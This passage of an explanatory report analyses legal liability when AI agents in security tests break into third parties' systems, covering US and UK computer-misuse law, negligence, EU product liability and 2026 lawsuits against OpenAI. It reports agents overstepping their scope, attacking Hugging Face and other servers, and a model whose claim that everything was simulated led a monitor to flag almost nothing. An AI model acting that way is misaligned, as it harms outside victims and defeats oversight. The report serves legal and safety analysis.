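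Several of these duties correspond to specific failures. Checking that a task can be solved matters because two of Anthropic's models searched elsewhere after their targets became unreachable, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had impossible tasks. Anthropic also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a false claim of no access may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

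The monitoring duty is harder to get right. Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions. In its own trial, a monitor that checked transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it might catch both kinds of case.

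AISI has made similar changes. It now requires staff to justify internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Irregular has promised to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and assumptions, and to publish a white paper on good practice.

If only the evaluator verifies that the network is closed, the laboratory will again rely on a claim it has not checked. Anthropic says it will do more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, which could solve this problem if that work includes testing the connection itself. Anthropic's published practices set no deadline for notifying outside victims and do not say whether the laboratory or the evaluator should notify them. OpenAI says it will set up clearer processes for notifying others of incidents as part of a review of how it works with outside testers.

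## Who is legally liable for unauthorised access

The supplier whose orders server the bookshop's agents attacked might want someone punished, or only want its costs paid. For punishment, a prosecutor has to find a person or firm that broke a computer-misuse law. For payment, a civil court has to find one that owes the supplier money. Neither has to settle who was morally to blame.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

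The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes nearly every machine on the internet. The British equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Both laws make unauthorised access a crime only if the accused had a particular state of mind.

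| Offence | What the accused must have intended or known about the access | What the prosecutor must prove about damage |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intended to access the computer without authorisation | Nothing |
| US: recklessly causing damage | The same | The accused was reckless about it |
| US: causing damage and loss | The same | Both occurred |
| UK: unauthorised access | Intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised | Nothing |
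| UK: impairing a computer | Knew the act was unauthorised | The accused intended it or was reckless about it |

These requirements are easy to meet when someone deliberately uses agents to break into systems. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, picked their victims and knew that nobody had consented. The requirements are much harder to meet when a firm starts a test believing that its agents will stay in scope. According to Just Security, a legal-analysis site, most ordinary American criminal laws require the accused to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal. In the bookshop case, the crucial fact is that another company ran the server.

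In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see recklessness as a way round this difficulty. They note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model some connection to the outside world. But the CFAA applies recklessness only to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the access.

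The two cases they cite leave the same problem unresolved. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. Schneier asks how OpenAI's case differs, since both experiments escaped from a laboratory. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, so he clearly intended to gain access even if the damage was an accident. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had sent on purpose but that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. OpenAI does not appear to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

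American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. This rule, called wilful blindness, would apply to a test leader who strongly suspected that the target list included other companies' machines and told staff not to look, but not to one who never thought about it.

A prosecutor also could not easily prove knowledge by combining what different people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew separately. But no employee of the testing firm knew who ran the orders server, and treating the contents of the reconnaissance agent's input as the firm's knowledge would be a new step for a court.

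An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it can't change what a prosecutor has to prove.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in British law, because the basic offence does not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system. The law firm thinks OpenAI lacked the necessary intent. The bookshop's test leader might well have had it, because the leader meant the agents to get into whatever machines they selected, and the British Act does not require intent to access a particular computer. The leader's defence would be that they did not know the access was unauthorised.

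The British government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the plans give the police new powers and aim to help security professionals do their jobs. Campaigners want a legal defence for legitimate security work, which would help the testing firm more than the supplier.

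### Applying the laws to the bookshop

If the bookshop's four agents run on a model that another company developed, the case involves the bookshop as client, the testing firm, the model developer and the supplier.

The bookshop is unlikely to have committed a crime, because it excluded third-party systems and did not know that the agents would attack one. Its signature does not protect the testing firm, because under the British Act access is unauthorised unless someone entitled to control that kind of access has consented. The bookshop might be entitled to control access to its own order records, but not to the supplier's software or other customers' data.

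The testing firm is the most exposed to liability, since it built the team of agents and started the run. The British offence of impairing a computer covers people who cause an act as well as those who do it themselves, so the firm could not avoid liability by arguing that no employee typed the command. It would instead argue that its staff did not know the access was unauthorised. That defence would fail for commands issued after the supplier complained if the test leader had read the complaint and let the agents continue, because the leader would then know that those commands were unauthorised.

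The model developer is further removed from the unauthorised access. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. A developer that sells to professional testers normally expects lawful use, but this would be harder to argue if it knew that a particular customer kept attacking other people's systems without permission.

The supplier is the victim and can report a crime in either country. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but the British Act contains no such right.

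### The Coalfire arrests

Human testers can be jailed if the wrong body consented to their test. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa at night and set off an alarm. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired them. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the branch had authorised physical tests at five locations.

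The testers showed their papers to the deputies who responded. According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement for the testers' side, six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them charged with burglary. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such work.

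The testers' client, the Judicial Branch, confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said that it had not intended or anticipated forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. So the dispute concerned both who could authorise a test of the courthouse and which actions the client had agreed to.

Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security* reports that prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing in October 2019 and later dropped them. The testers, DeMercurio and Wynn, sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay them $600,000. DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but no court ruled on who could consent to a test of the building.

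The bookshop's testing firm would be in a weaker position than Coalfire. DeMercurio and Wynn could produce a document that covered the courthouse, even if the sheriff rejected it, but the firm's document excludes the supplier's server. The two men could also stop and explain themselves, whereas an agent team might send thousands of commands before anyone at the supplier worked out whom to call.

### Claims for compensation

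The bookshop could sue the testing firm for breaking the rules of engagement, but the supplier generally couldn't, because it is not a party to that contract. If the supplier's contract with the bookshop forbids security tests without the supplier's consent, the supplier might sue the bookshop, which could then try to recover the money from the testing firm. That would be easier if the firm had given the bookshop an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses. Even then, the bookshop could recover only what the firm is able to pay, and the indemnity would not protect it from prosecution.

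#### Negligence and the kinds of loss it covers

To win a negligence claim, the supplier would have to show that the testing firm owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The missing ownership check is good evidence of carelessness.

Showing a recoverable loss may be the harder part of a negligence claim. English and American courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. If the supplier spent a week checking a server that turned out to be undamaged, it might recover nothing. Whether erased data counts as damaged property is less settled.

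The CFAA covers losses more broadly. A victim can claim the reasonable cost of investigating an attack and restoring its systems, as well as revenue lost while its service was interrupted. When the harm is only financial, the loss must reach $5,000 within a year. If the supplier pays $3,000 for an investigation and loses $4,000 in sales while the server is down, its $7,000 loss meets that threshold. If the server had kept running, the $3,000 spent on the investigation would have been too little.

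But the supplier would first have to prove a violation of the CFAA, including the intent to gain access. The CFAA also bars claims for negligent software design, so the supplier could not use it to sue the model developer merely for carelessness in designing the model.

#### Employees, agents and subagents

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the test leader was careless, the supplier could therefore sue the firm, which probably has more money than the test leader. Clients are usually not liable in this way for independent contractors, so the bookshop would be liable mainly for its own carelessness, such as hiring a firm it knew to be incompetent.

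Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, seems at first to fit delegation among AI agents. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the client for what the subagent does. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the orchestrator would be responsible for what the exploit agent does.

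The objection is that neither of them is an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement* says a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. An orchestrator has no money and owes no legal duties. Delegation within the team therefore has no legal effect of its own, and all four AI agents are the testing firm's tools.

This partly helps the supplier, because the firm can't argue that the orchestrator exceeded its authority, as it might with a contractor who disobeyed instructions. But people aren't automatically liable when a tool goes wrong, so the supplier still has to show that someone was careless or rely on a law that doesn't require carelessness.

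A court could instead treat the firm as if its AI agents were employees, but it would then need a way to decide whether they had acted carelessly. If it judged each agent separately, it might not find the exploit agent careless, because that agent had only an address. The attack would look clearly careless if the court compared the whole team with one human tester who had the supplier's name and the rules of engagement. The second comparison seems fairer to the supplier, which had no say in how the firm divided the work.

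### Product liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or first put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the systems that caused the incidents earlier that year.

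A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A testing system that can't distinguish its client's machines from a stranger's might well qualify. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. In technically very complex cases, they can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help a claimant who had no access to the agents' logs.

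The directive would not help the supplier, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. It does not cover the supplier's lost sales or investigation costs. If the attack erased a family history that a customer had uploaded for printing, the customer might have a claim.

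The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, might also have helped companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Businesses with fault-based claims still depend on each country's rules.

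| Route | Whom the supplier would sue | What it could recover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | The testing firm | Investigation, repairs and revenue lost during an interruption | Proving that the firm intended the access |
| Contract | The bookshop | What the contract allows, often up to a limit | Finding a term that the bookshop broke |
| Negligence, including an employee's | The testing firm | Property damage and the losses that follow from it | Purely financial loss usually doesn't count |
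| EU product liability | The system's manufacturer | Nothing for a company's own losses | Only individuals can claim |

### When several companies' agents work together

One firm built and runs all four of the bookshop's agents, so the supplier at least knows whom to sue. Working that out would be harder if the orchestrator had, during the test, brought in a reconnaissance agent from one company and an exploit agent from another.

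In a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site, Anita Srinivasan argues that liability rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised it. The rules for component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose other agents while it works. An employer's liability depends on someone having authorised the work, but perhaps no human approved the combination of agents that did it. Courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers only if the records show what each contributed.

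Srinivasan also discusses AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' systems interact. But its wording could apply to all of them. The bigger gap is that AB 316 does not divide damages among the companies, and each company can still dispute causation or blame the others.

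Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff, a way to trace each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for sharing liability. The rules could make each company liable for the full damages and leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves. They could instead divide the damages by fault, or presume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

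The presumption would spare a victim from reconstructing the whole run before suing. It would also give the orchestrator's developer a reason to choose other companies' agents carefully and keep good records. But an orchestrator is not always at fault, and its developer may have sold it years earlier to a firm that removed its checks. The rule would be little help against a group with no orchestrator, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it might encourage designers to build teams without one.

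For security tests, it seems better to hold the firm that sells the test liable to outsiders for the whole team of agents, whoever built the parts. That firm agrees the scope, chooses the agents and can buy insurance. It can also negotiate indemnities with its suppliers, which an outsider whose server is attacked cannot do. The main objection is that the firm would sometimes pay when it had done nothing wrong, for instance if public records named the wrong owner. A small firm might also be unable to pay, and the victim would then be better off with a claim against every company involved.

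The EU's revised directive already does part of this for the individuals it protects. The manufacturer of a finished product and the maker of a defective component can each be liable for the full damage if the component was under the manufacturer's control. Courts will have to decide whether that covers an agent that an orchestrator chose on its own.

### Legal action after the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have brought charges over any of the year's incidents, and none of the attacked companies appears to have sued. The cases against OpenAI have come from a non-profit and state officials.

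The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. It wants a court order barring the company from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing such access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's unfair-competition and computer-crime laws. It alleges that OpenAI's officers or employees caused the unauthorised access with actual knowledge or through wilful blindness.

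The complaint also invokes AB 316, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law may prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents were solely responsible, but LASST's computer-crime claim still requires proof that someone at the company knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. To win on these claims, the state need not show that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into anything. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

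California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also accuses the company of misleading statements about safety. The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified.

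National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Other officials are still gathering evidence. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken consumer-protection law, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September.

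Australia considered criminal charges over a different incident. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data also gained access to private files containing general Medicare data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that by November, the government did not expect the company to face any penalty.

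The government instead plans a new AI safety regulator and is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws of this type usually punish an organisation for not stopping a wrong, without requiring proof that its leaders intended or knew of it. An Australian version could apply to a company whose agents attacked a system that nobody there had chosen to target. The government also plans to set a deadline for companies to tell those affected, and to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time.
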